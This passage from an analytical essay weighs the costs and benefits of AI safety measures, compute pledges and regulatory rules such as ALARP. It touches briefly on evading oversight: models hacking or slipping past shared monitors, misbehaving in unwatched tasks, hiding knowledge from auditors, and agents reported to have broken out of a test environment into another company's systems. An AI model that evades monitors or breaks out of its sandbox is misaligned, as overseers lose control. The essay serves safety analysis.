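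Gan finds a similar gap for the overall pace of research. The pace that is best for the three companies jointly lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and lowers the risk from 75% to 6%. If one company adopts that pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from joint adoption. Unlike the two-developer example, this model counts the risk from every company's system, regardless of which company finishes first, so one company's restraint still helps. The extreme slowdown depends on his assumptions, above all that safety research keeps making progress during the wait. If the added delay is limited to 12 months, the best common pace leaves a 47% risk.

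He also shows that, even without a rule, companies would slow to the joint pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would add to the risk from every company's systems. In practice, companies publish late and incompletely, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

A rule works only if each developer can check that the others comply, because a developer that cheats keeps the 13 days that the rest give up. An auditor can't tell from the number of operations whether a developer ran a filter that takes under 1% of training compute, but could run the agreed filter on a random sample of the training text and look for anything that should have been removed. The auditor would also have to confirm that the sample came from the text the developer actually used, for example by comparing it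 with records made during training. Testing the finished model for the removed knowledge is a useful second check, though a developer could train the model not to reveal it. A measure that changes the training method is harder to verify, because the auditor needs to see the code and evidence that the final run used it.

The auditor also has to be independent. Anthropic says that outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company and must publish their findings. It thinks that, ideally, third parties should decide which developers have to make a case for their safety and whether that case is good enough, and countries should align their standards. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a competitor may not learn whether the others have kept their word.

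Cheaper measures need less policing. If skipping the 6% version saves a developer $60 million and audits catch one cheat in five, the fine has to exceed $300 million to make cheating unprofitable. For the 1% version, it has to exceed $50 million. The detection rate is illustrative, and these figures leave out the value of arriving earlier. Competition law may hinder agreements between companies. Gan notes that US authorities judge joint work on standards case by case, and he would treat safety standards and limits on research pace separately from agreements on prices or output.

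A rule that leaves out some developers can still be worthwhile. In the original condition, the whole group under the rule now takes the place of the careful developer, and s is the chance that a member of the group arrives first. If that chance is 80% and the outsiders carry twice the group's risk, the 6% measure loses 3.2 points. This is within the limit of 3.8, so the measure meets the condition, although a single developer with a 50% chance of arriving first should have refused it.

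## Choosing among several measures on a limited budget

A developer can be right to reject a measure that is well worth its cost, because the same compute might lower the risk more if used elsewhere. In the running case, a $10 million measure breaks even for Americans if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 3 in a billion, and researchers could probably think of dozens of measures that do that. No developer can adopt them all, because each one adds cost or delay, and delay can help a less careful rival.

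### Ranking the measures, then ranking them again

The usual way to spend a limited budget is to divide each measure's relative cut in risk by the compute it uses, adopt the measure with the highest ratio, and recalculate the other ratios before choosing again. Recalculating matters whenever two measures act on the same danger.

For illustration, suppose a developer will use up to 5% of training compute for safety, and that biological misuse accounts for 10% of the baseline risk, cyberattacks for 20% and loss of control for 50%. A data filter would remove 60% of the biological risk, and training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests would remove 80%. Training that makes the model's reasoning easier to monitor would remove 12% of the loss-of-control risk. Training the model to refuse help with cyberattacks would remove 20% of the cyberattack risk. The table gives each reduction as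 a share of the whole baseline risk.

| Measure | Cost | Cut on its own | Cut per 1% of compute | Cut once the filter is in place | Cut per 1% of compute then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology filter | 1% | 6% | 6 | already bought | – |
| Refusing biology requests | 2% | 8% | 4 | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| Readable reasoning | 2% | 6% | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| Refusing cyberattack requests | 2% | 4% | 2 | 4% | 2 |

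The developer can remove more risk by replacing one of the top three measures, training the model to refuse biology requests, with the cyberattack training. The top three use up the budget and seem to remove 20% of the risk when their separate effects are added together. But the filter leaves only 4 of the original 10 points of biological risk, so the refusal training removes 80% of 4, or 3.2 points, and drops from second place to last. The top three therefore remove 15.2% of the risk, while the set with the cyberattack training removes 16%.

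The difference is small because the example assumes that refusals stop 80% of the people who get past the filter. If refusals mainly stop people the filter would have stopped anyway, they might add only 1%, and the top three measures would remove 13%.

Choosing measures in order of risk reduction per unit of compute can also go wrong when measures are large compared with the budget. Suppose one measure uses 1% of training compute and removes 3% of the risk, while another uses 5% and removes 10%. The first has the better ratio, but if the budget can't cover both, a developer that starts with it removes 3% of the risk when it could have removed 10%. With four measures there are only 16 combinations, so the developer can check them all.

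Some measures are worth more together. A program that checks a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour achieves little if the reasoning is unreadable, and readable reasoning achieves little if nobody checks it. Ranked separately, both would come near the bottom, so the developer should treat the pair as one item. (The table assumes that the developer already has such a program.)

### How costs and cuts combine

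Ten measures that each add 1% to training compute together add 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 10.5%, if each applies to a run that the others have already lengthened. At 6% each, ten would add 79%. Trend delays simply add up, because the formula for them takes a logarithm, so ten delays of 2.3 days make about 23 days.

Some overheads add up. Ten filters that each read the original text once and use 1% of training compute would together use 10%. But filters may be able to share work. About 70% of the compute for O'Brien and colleagues' filter went to preparation, so if the same preparation could serve two filters, the second would add about 0.25% of training compute instead of 0.83%. After adopting each measure, a developer should therefore recalculate both the compute each remaining measure would need and the reduction in risk it would bring.

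The standard formula for combined cuts is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

When measures fail independently, each removes its fraction of the risk that the others leave. Ten measures that each remove 5% then remove 40% together, a little less than the 50% one gets by adding. Independence here means that the cases one measure misses are no harder than average for the others. If all ten succeed and fail in the same cases, together they remove only 5%, and nine-tenths of the spending is wasted.

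Applying the formula to the total risk can even give an impossible answer. For the filter and the biology refusals, it gives a reduction of 1 − 0.94 × 0.92, or 13.5%, which is more than the entire biological risk. The analyst has to apply the formula within the pathway, where the reduction is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 92% of the biological risk, which is 9.2% of the total.

Partial dependence is more realistic than either extreme. In the next table, each safeguard stops 90% of attacks. In the middle column, 5% of attacks come from people skilled enough to defeat every safeguard, and the safeguards fail independently against everyone else. All values are illustrative.

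| Number of safeguards | Attacks that succeed if failures are independent | If 5% of attacks defeat everything | If all safeguards fail together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

A third safeguard that stops nine-tenths of attacks on its own also stops nine-tenths of those that get past the first two if the three fail independently, but it stops hardly any of them if they come from a few attackers who can defeat all three. Safeguards often share a weakness. Two monitors built from the same language model probably overlook the same tricks. A thief who copies the parameters of a monitored model escapes every monitor the developer runs, although the stolen model still lacks whatever a filter kept out of its training data. A developer that already has one good monitor may therefore gain more from a mediocre measure of a different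 kind than from another good monitor.

### Better techniques or a larger budget

People who want safer AI can also try to change the budget. Buck Shlegeris, who heads an AI safety research group, set out a simple model of this in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). In the model, a developer trades an AI system's safety against its usefulness and will give up only a limited amount of usefulness. People who care about safety can develop better techniques, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. In the example with four measures, raising the budget from 5% to 7% of training compute covers all of them and removes 19.2% of the risk. Halving the compute each measure needs removes the same share of the risk and uses only 3.5% of training compute.

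Shlegeris thinks the model fits two situations. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risk, but people who do care can put pressure on it, for example valuable employees who might threaten to quit. The developer then agrees to changes up to some total cost and lets those people choose them. In both situations, whoever chooses wants the largest cut in risk for the cost, so the ranking method predicts which measures the developer will adopt.

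The model doesn't hold when the pressure comes from outsiders who see the risks differently. A company that wants to calm angry employees will choose whatever calms them using the least of its budget. If outside assessors have to convince a particular audience, the company will work on measures the assessors can explain to that audience. Legislators may require specific measures years in advance, after companies have lobbied them, and will prefer measures that an inspector can verify. In all these cases, a company can end up adopting a weak measure instead of a very effective one because the weak one is easier to see or explain.

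A legal limit on total risk would avoid this, since a company would meet it in the cheapest way, but Shlegeris doubts it would work. He expects companies to impose roughly a 10 or 20% annual risk of AI takeover, which governments would find intolerable if they believed it. So if a company were assessed as within a legal limit, he would distrust the risk assessment.

Shlegeris suggests that advocates who rely on outside pressure should rank measures by how much of their influence each one would use up. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of getting a company to adopt the biology filter and a 15% chance of getting it to adopt readable reasoning. If adopted, each removes 6% of the risk, so the expected cuts are 3.6% and 0.9%, a much larger gap than you would expect from the difference in compute. He also favours measures that still work if a company adopts them half-heartedly. A filter is a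 reasonable candidate because auditors can check its results.

### A required tax that changes with capability

A developer that sets aside 5% of every training run assumes that each generation of models needs about the same effort. Let C be the total invested so far in making a technology more capable, and S the safety investment needed to keep its risk acceptable. The required safety tax is S / C, and a safety tax function gives its value at each level of capability.

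For some problems, the required tax falls almost to zero once somebody finds a solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, solved the problem of noisy signals and take few resources to use. In computer security, however, defenders have to keep working because each new system gives attackers new openings. Most dangerous technologies probably combine the two patterns. The required tax starts low, because a weak technology can't do much harm, and rises to a peak while people are still learning how to make the technology safe. It then settles at the level needed to apply what they have learned. For AI, the peak may come when systems are somewhat more capable than people.

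Suppose four generations of models each cost $1 billion to train, and the required taxes are 1%, 5%, 30% and 8%. A constant tax of 11% raises the $440 million needed in total, but it overspends by $100 million on the first generation and falls $190 million short on the third. If the third generation causes a catastrophe, the surplus planned for the fourth is useless.

The developer can't save chip-hours for the peak, but it can save money, and it can use the early surplus for research that lowers the peak. A sudden peak is harder to handle than a gradual one of the same height, because the developer might have to move most of its staff and chips to safety within weeks. Nobody knows the shape of this curve for AI, and a stricter standard for acceptable risk raises the whole curve.

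In a forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that companies devote a larger share of compute to safety as their models become more capable. The share would reach 25% by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into a single number, and would rise further after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of capital costs. To compare dangers, ptd assumes that every 5 points doubles the possible damage. On that assumption, with a 2026 attack that cost $3 to 6 billion as the baseline, damage on the scale of the Chernobyl disaster, estimated at $700 billion, becomes possible at roughly 203 to 208 points.

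ptd admits that the link between index points and danger is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is no firmer, because reactor engineers know what their safety spending has to prevent. It would also be a coincidence if two such different technologies needed the same share. The useful part of the proposal is that a measured level of capability triggers the spending, so a company can't keep postponing it to a more convenient year.

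### Spending heavily on the few most dangerous tasks

The usual objection to expensive safety measures is that a competitor without them will charge less. This assumes that the developer applies them to everything. Some people who work on AI safety argue that a developer could capture much of the benefit by applying them only to the most dangerous tasks, which may make up less than 1% of the total. If a share s of the compute for ordinary use goes to such tasks, and handling them safely takes M times as much compute as usual, the total rises by

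s × (M − 1).

If a developer uses 100 times the usual compute (M = 100) on 0.1% of tasks (s = 0.1%), total compute rises by about 10%. Doing the same for every task would multiply the total by 100. With the extra compute, the developer could have several models check each step of the selected tasks, or use a special model that it had tested far more thoroughly.

The developer first has to find the dangerous tasks. Some are obvious, such as changes to an AI company's own training code or to the database of a nuclear weapons programme. Customers might also identify some by choosing to pay more for a safer system when a mistake would ruin them. Companies can also arrange their work so that few tasks are dangerous, just as they let only a few employees withdraw money from the company's bank account.

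When a model is in use, a developer can separate dangerous tasks from harmless ones and concentrate safety spending on the dangerous ones. This is harder to do in training, which produces one set of parameters for all tasks. A 6% efficiency penalty therefore applies to the whole run, even if the measure is useful for only one task in a thousand. The developer could train a separate, safer model for dangerous tasks, but it would have to pay for another training run, which makes sense only if that model is small or customers pay a lot for it.

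OpenAI has adopted a moderate version of this. In August 2026 it introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. If, for illustration, that work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 2% to the company's total compute cost. OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

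This approach reduces risk only in the tasks the developer picks out. If those tasks are 1% of the total and carry 70% of the risk, and handling them with ten times the compute removes half of that, total risk falls by 35% for about 9% more compute (these figures are again illustrative). The approach doesn't reduce the other 30% of the risk, which is in tasks that looked harmless. This is a serious weakness for loss of control, because a system trying to cause harm would be more likely to do it during a task nobody was watching closely. A commenter on the Redwood Research post adds that capable models may learn to hack the monitors. Many monitors might then fail at once, however much compute the developer gives them.

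### Spending the compute on research instead

A developer could also give the compute to safety researchers. By Epoch AI's estimate, 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4 would train about 160 models of the size O'Brien and colleagues used. That would support a large research programme, including many of the comparisons needed to show whether a measure's penalty grows as models get larger.

If research has a probability q of finding a method that removes a fraction h of the risk in each of n later generations, it beats a measure that removes a fraction f in one generation when, roughly,

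q × h × n > f.

If successful research would remove 10% of the risk in each of three generations, and the measure in the running case removes 5% in one, research is the better choice when its chance of success is above about 17%. The required chance is lower if rivals also adopt the method, and higher if much of the risk comes from the next model, because the results may arrive too late for that one.

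Extra compute helps only if the researchers are short of it. A team with plenty of chips and few good ideas would gain more from another researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI described compute as a "gating factor" for research progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If AI systems do most of the research, a developer can turn chips into safety research almost directly, which strengthens the case for a large research budget. The same systems could also work on capabilities, so the developer still has to reserve chips for safety work.

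### Promises to spend a fixed share

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), saying it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work.

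The company disbanded the new team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set its compute budget every quarter, and between budgets its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more. One of these people said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. *OpenAI #16*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of it was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed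 OpenAI kept the better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI gives a different account of what it promised. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2024 that the company had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI also told US senators that the promise had never been for one team and that it was keeping it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI said there that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI reserved the compute for controlling superintelligent systems, in addition to its safety work on current models. Counting all safety work toward the 20% therefore makes the promise much weaker.

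Even the amount is unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute tripled each year (an illustrative rate), 20% of the 2023 amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three. At 5% of the 2023 amount a year, the figure after one year would be 1.7%, within the range the team reportedly received. The four years don't end until July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI may not have broken its promise, and a promise that can be read that way hardly limits what a company can do.

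More recent commitments mostly don't specify a share for safety. None of the four commitments in the White House Accord, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* lists them, sets a share of compute or spending. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, but it mentions no fixed share of compute. Free Press Journal's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities* reports Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Meta has committed most of its computing capacity to serving users instead of having AI systems improve themselves. That might slow the development of dangerous systems, but it doesn't reserve anything for safety.

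Restricting a risky use of compute doesn't automatically help safety either. When OpenAI moved its work on Astra into more secure facilities in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to that class of models fell by 59.2% within a week. About 85% of the freed chips went to work on other models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

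Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide up their compute, have independent auditors check the figures, and then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, that research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves by a year, which they think is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

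This proposal fixes several faults in the 2023 promise. Auditors would see all of a company's compute and weight old and new chips differently, so a company couldn't meet its quota with its worst cluster. They would still have to decide which research counts as safety. Training with human feedback makes models both safer and more useful, so a company could label it either way. In the full version, Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could enforce a 15% cap on capability research fairly well, but they couldn't reliably tell a company that uses 4% of its compute for safety from one that uses none.

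## Reaching a decision: rules and a full worked case

So far, a measure has counted as worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Regulators of dangerous industries often use other rules, which can give a different answer on the same numbers.

### Three rules

That expected-value rule puts every consequence on one scale, including deaths from delay. But it sets no upper limit on risk, so anyone who expects enormous benefits from AI can use it to justify a very high risk, such as the 97% chance of death in Bostrom's simplest calculation.

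Under a ceiling, a regulator fixes the highest acceptable risk, and the developer must bring the risk below it or stop. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats the yearly risk that a plant kills a given member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

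If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, a 10% risk over ten years would give each person about a 1% chance of dying per year, a hundred times the nuclear limit. A 1% risk over ten years would be ten times the limit. A single measure that removes 5% of the risk hardly changes this. A developer with only such measures, each removing 5% of the remaining risk, would need 45 of them to bring a 10% risk down to 1%, and 90 to reach the nuclear limit. If each measure added 1% to training compute, 45 of them would add 56%.

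Koessler and colleagues argue that a ceiling stops a company from deciding what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. It also leaves the company free to meet the limit in the cheapest way. Besides the weak estimates, the main drawback is that a company just below the ceiling has no reason to reduce the risk further, even if another $10 million would buy a reduction worth $1.7 trillion.

The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) takes its meaning from a 1949 case about a coal mine. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road in a mine secure. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this wasn't reasonably practicable, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed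 to avert it on the other. The owner was excused only if that sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as reasonably practicable". Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the phrase's meaning from the Edwards case, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. In practice, a company may reject a safety measure as too expensive only if the cost divided by the benefit exceeds a disproportion factor. HSE has no formula for this factor, but its nuclear inspectors start from 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

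HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 annual chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. HSE considers it unlikely that this figure would be multiplied by a factor of more than 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

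The legal basis is weaker than this suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and came before the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that no authoritative case supports its view that the factor should rise with the risk. It defends this view by arguing that errors in the estimates do more harm when the risk is high, so a bias towards safety partly makes up for them. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call ALARP vague and say it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation.

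The table applies the three rules to the same illustrative numbers. The ceiling is 1% over ten years, the disproportion factor is 10, and in the last row AI would end all deaths.

| Cost, baseline risk and absolute cut | Expected value | Ceiling | ALARP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 million, 10% risk, cut of 0.5 points | Adopt | Adopt, with much more besides, or stop | Adopt |
| $60 million, 1% risk, cut of 0.05 points | Adopt | Not required | Adopt |
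| $60 million, 1% risk, cut of 10 in a billion | Refuse | Not required | Adopt |
| 2.3-day delay, 1% risk, cut of 0.0015 points | Refuse | Not required | Adopt |

In the third row, the cut in risk is below the break-even of 18 in a billion, so the measure costs 1.8 times as much as it is worth, which isn't grossly disproportionate. The last row is more troubling. HSE lets a company count only its own costs, which leaves out people who die waiting for a late model. Counting them wouldn't change the answer, because the delay would cause about 390,000 deaths and the measure would prevent 120,000, and a ratio of about three isn't grossly disproportionate either. A disproportion factor makes sense when the sacrifice is money, but when it is lives, the factor can require a developer to cause three deaths to prevent one.

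If a delay means that a company sells its output later, HSE allows it to count only the interest on the deferred income as a cost, as with oil that stays in the ground while engineers repair a platform. Under that rule, a 13-day delay to a model that earns $10 billion a year would cost about $18 million at 5% interest. But a model goes out of date even if nobody uses it, so the developer could fairly argue that it has lost the sales for good, which would cost $356 million (all figures are illustrative).

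Many industries combine two of the rules, setting a ceiling on risk and applying ALARP below it. ALARP seems the best of the three rules for a measure that costs only money, because it places the burden of proof on the company, which knows the most about the measure and has the most reason to call it too expensive. Expected value is safer for a measure that takes time.

### When people dispute the probabilities

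People who disagree about a probability can still agree on a decision if every estimate they take seriously leads to the same choice. Suppose estimates of the baseline risk run from 0.1% to 10%, and estimates of the relative cut from 0.15% to 5%. The absolute cut is then between 1.5 and 5,000 in a million. If the developer pays for the measure in money, the cut needed to justify it is at most 0.018 in a million, so every estimate in the range favors the measure. If the developer instead accepts a 2.3-day delay and AI would end all deaths, the cut needed is 48 in a million. That falls within the range, so the decision depends on whose estimates are right.

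Planning for the worst gives a silly answer here if it is taken literally, as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A catastrophe can happen with or without the measure, so the worst outcome of adopting it is a catastrophe plus a wasted $10 million, compared with a catastrophe alone if the developer refuses. A developer following this rule would therefore refuse, even though the measure makes a catastrophe less likely.

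A more sensible version compares estimates instead of outcomes. The decider works out each option's expected result under every estimate, then picks the option whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. Some experts expect the measure to cut the risk by 5% in relative terms, while others expect it to backfire and raise the risk by 1.5% in relative terms, like the earlier filter with side effects. Under the less favourable estimate, adopting the measure leaves the risk at 10.15%, while refusing leaves it at 10%, so the decider refuses again.

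The decider could instead minimise the largest possible regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result possible under the same estimate. The largest regret is 0.5 points for refusing and 0.15 for adopting, so this decider adopts. Expected value gives the same answer unless the chance of backfiring is above 77%. Minimising regret seems the better of the cautious rules for a safety measure, because the others ignore how much the measure might help.

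HSE deals with uncertainty by making it harder to refuse a safety measure. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a company hasn't made a compelling case for refusing when its ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than threefold. The illustrative discounts on the biology filter changed its estimated benefit fortyfold. With that much uncertainty and a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to show that the filter's cost was about 400 times its benefit before it could refuse.

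### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Another worry about expected value is that a large enough loss can justify anything. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause astronomical harm unless you hand over your wallet. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can name a harm so large that paying looks like the better bet. Someone could defend almost any safety measure in the same way, since a $10 million measure breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 in a billion.

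Experts have not agreed on when a probability is too small to act on, but one possible threshold comes from the British nuclear limits, which treat a risk of death of one in a million a year, or about ten in a million over ten years, as broadly acceptable. By that standard, the worry about acting on tiny probabilities begins to apply when the measure cuts the absolute risk by less than ten in a million, or 0.001 percentage points. The running case's cuts of 0.5 and 0.05 points are 500 and 50 times that threshold, and the heavily discounted cut of 0.0015 points is 1.5 times it. For cuts between ten in a million and 3 in a billion, the case for the measure depends on multiplying a very small probability by a very large number.

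Even at the line, the comparison with Pascal's mugging is a little unfair. The measure costs each American three cents and cuts their risk of death by ten in a million, which is worth $100 to each of them at the usual value of a statistical life. Most people would accept that trade for their own safety, without considering the fate of humanity.

Small reductions in risk also add up. A thousand measures that each lower the risk by five in a million would together lower it by 0.5 percentage points, at a cost of $10 billion. A developer that rejected each measure as too small would miss the full reduction, so it should apply any such threshold to its safety programme as a whole.

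### The running case in full

The full solution uses the illustrative values from earlier sections. The adopter and its only rival are equally likely to finish first, the rival's system is twice as risky, and leads have a standard deviation of 120 days. AI would end all deaths, and any delay by the developer postpones this for everyone by the same amount. Later decades are as dangerous as this one, and only people now alive count.

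The baseline risk, 10% or 1%, now covers both developers. The adopter accounts for a third of it, so if the measure removes 5% of the adopter's risk, total risk falls by only a third as much as in the simple calculation. The adopter either pays for more chips or accepts the trend delay.

The table shows each effect in chances in a million, and the middle columns use a 10% baseline risk. One chance in a million is worth $3.4 billion to Americans.

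| Cost and who bears it | Cut in risk | Lost to later dangers | Money | Delay | Lost lead | Net at 10% risk | Net at 1% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, adopter alone, rents chips | 1,667 | −234 | −0.003 | 0 | 0 | 1,433 | 164 |
| 1%, adopter alone, accepts delay | 1,667 | −234 | 0 | −48 | −525 | 860 | 64 |
| 1%, both developers, accept delay | 5,000 | −701 | 0 | −48 | 0 | 4,251 | 445 |
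| 6%, adopter alone, rents chips | 1,667 | −234 | −0.018 | 0 | 0 | 1,433 | 164 |
| 6%, adopter alone, accepts delay | 1,667 | −234 | 0 | −281 | −3,069 | −1,917 | −424 |
| 6%, both developers, accept delay | 5,000 | −701 | 0 | −281 | 0 | 4,018 | 212 |

The 1% version is worthwhile in every row. The 6% version fails only if one developer adopts it alone and accepts the delay. At a 10% baseline risk, it fails because of the lost lead. At a 1% baseline risk, the delay alone outweighs the benefit.

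The price of the chips is negligible. At a 1% baseline risk, paying $60 million for the 6% version would be worthwhile unless Americans valued a life at less than about $1,100. A developer that can rent the chips should therefore rent them. If every chip is in use, a developer can still adopt a version that other developers don't, provided its compute overhead is at most about 2.5% at a 10% baseline risk, or about 1.6% at a 1% baseline risk.

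The table slightly understates the measure's value. The rival's system would bring some of AI's benefits on time, and later dangers would also shorten the lives that the table counts as lost to delay or to the rival. Correcting for either wouldn't change whether a result is a gain or a loss.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

The next table changes one input at a time for a developer that adopts alone and accepts the delay. Figures in brackets apply at a 1% baseline risk and the others at 10%. When the rival's risk changes, the total baseline risk stays the same.

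| Input | Value used | When the 1% cost stops being worthwhile | When the 6% cost becomes worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative cut in the adopter's own risk | 5% | Below 1.9% (3.0%) | Above 12% (19%) |
| Rival's risk as a multiple of the adopter's | 2 | Above 3.7 (3.0) | Below 1.4 (0.9) |
| Standard deviation of leads | 120 days | Below 45 days (54) | Above 320 days (never) |
| Yearly growth in compute | Fivefold | Below 1.9-fold (2.7) | Above 43-fold (320) |
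| Share of the cut that lasts | 86% (98.5%) | Below 34% (60%) | Never |
| Baseline risk | 10% (1%) | Below 0.42% | Never |
| Share of deaths AI would prevent | All | Never | Never |
| Value of a life | $10 million | Never | Never |

The relative cut in risk is the most worrying input because it's the least certain and a plausible change to it reverses the answer. The heavily discounted 0.15% cut in total risk corresponds to a 0.45% cut in the adopter's own risk, far below the 1.9% needed to justify the 1% version. In that case, the developer should rent the chips or refuse the measure. The value of a life makes no difference here because both the cost and the benefit are measured in lives.

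It also wouldn't matter if AI prevented fewer deaths, because delay would then do less harm. But larger benefits can matter. If people lived 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, the 1% version would fail at a 1% baseline risk, though it passes again with the actual death rate.

Changing one input at a time can miss a reversal. At a 1% baseline risk, the 1% version passes if either the relative cut is 4% or compute grows threefold a year, but it fails if both are true. An analyst who finds that a version passes narrowly should therefore also try several slightly worse values together.

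A developer that rents chips has much less to worry about. It should refuse the measure only if it does almost nothing or adds risk, so the developer should focus on testing for side effects.

### How developers and lawmakers decide now

Companies' published policies mostly use a kind of ceiling, but they state it in terms of what a model can do, not the probability of harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. (The comparison predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.)

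OpenAI's policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applies this standard to Astra, the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient but didn't estimate the remaining probability of harm. "Sufficiently" could mean almost any level of risk, and the standard doesn't specify how much a company should spend to meet it. Anthropic's current policy does mention cost, in its promise about matching competitors' safeguards.

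Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. They would use a limit on risk to help set those thresholds. In 2024 they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict or too loose.

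The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach. According to the extracts in METR, companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may add estimates of risk, so they choose the levels themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

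The EU's AI Act comes closer to weighing cost against risk. As Koessler and colleagues note, it calls for measures "proportionate to the risks", taking into account their severity and probability. A developer could cite this to refuse a 6% measure with a very small effect. But the phrase comes with no equivalent of the disproportion factor, so a regulator and a company could reach different answers and both call them proportionate.

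OpenAI has proposed a burden of proof closer to the mine owner's. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as something to work towards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that later that year OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They left open who would enforce this.

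### What the 2026 pauses cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up training time for safety in 2026, which gives some idea of what developers will accept. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

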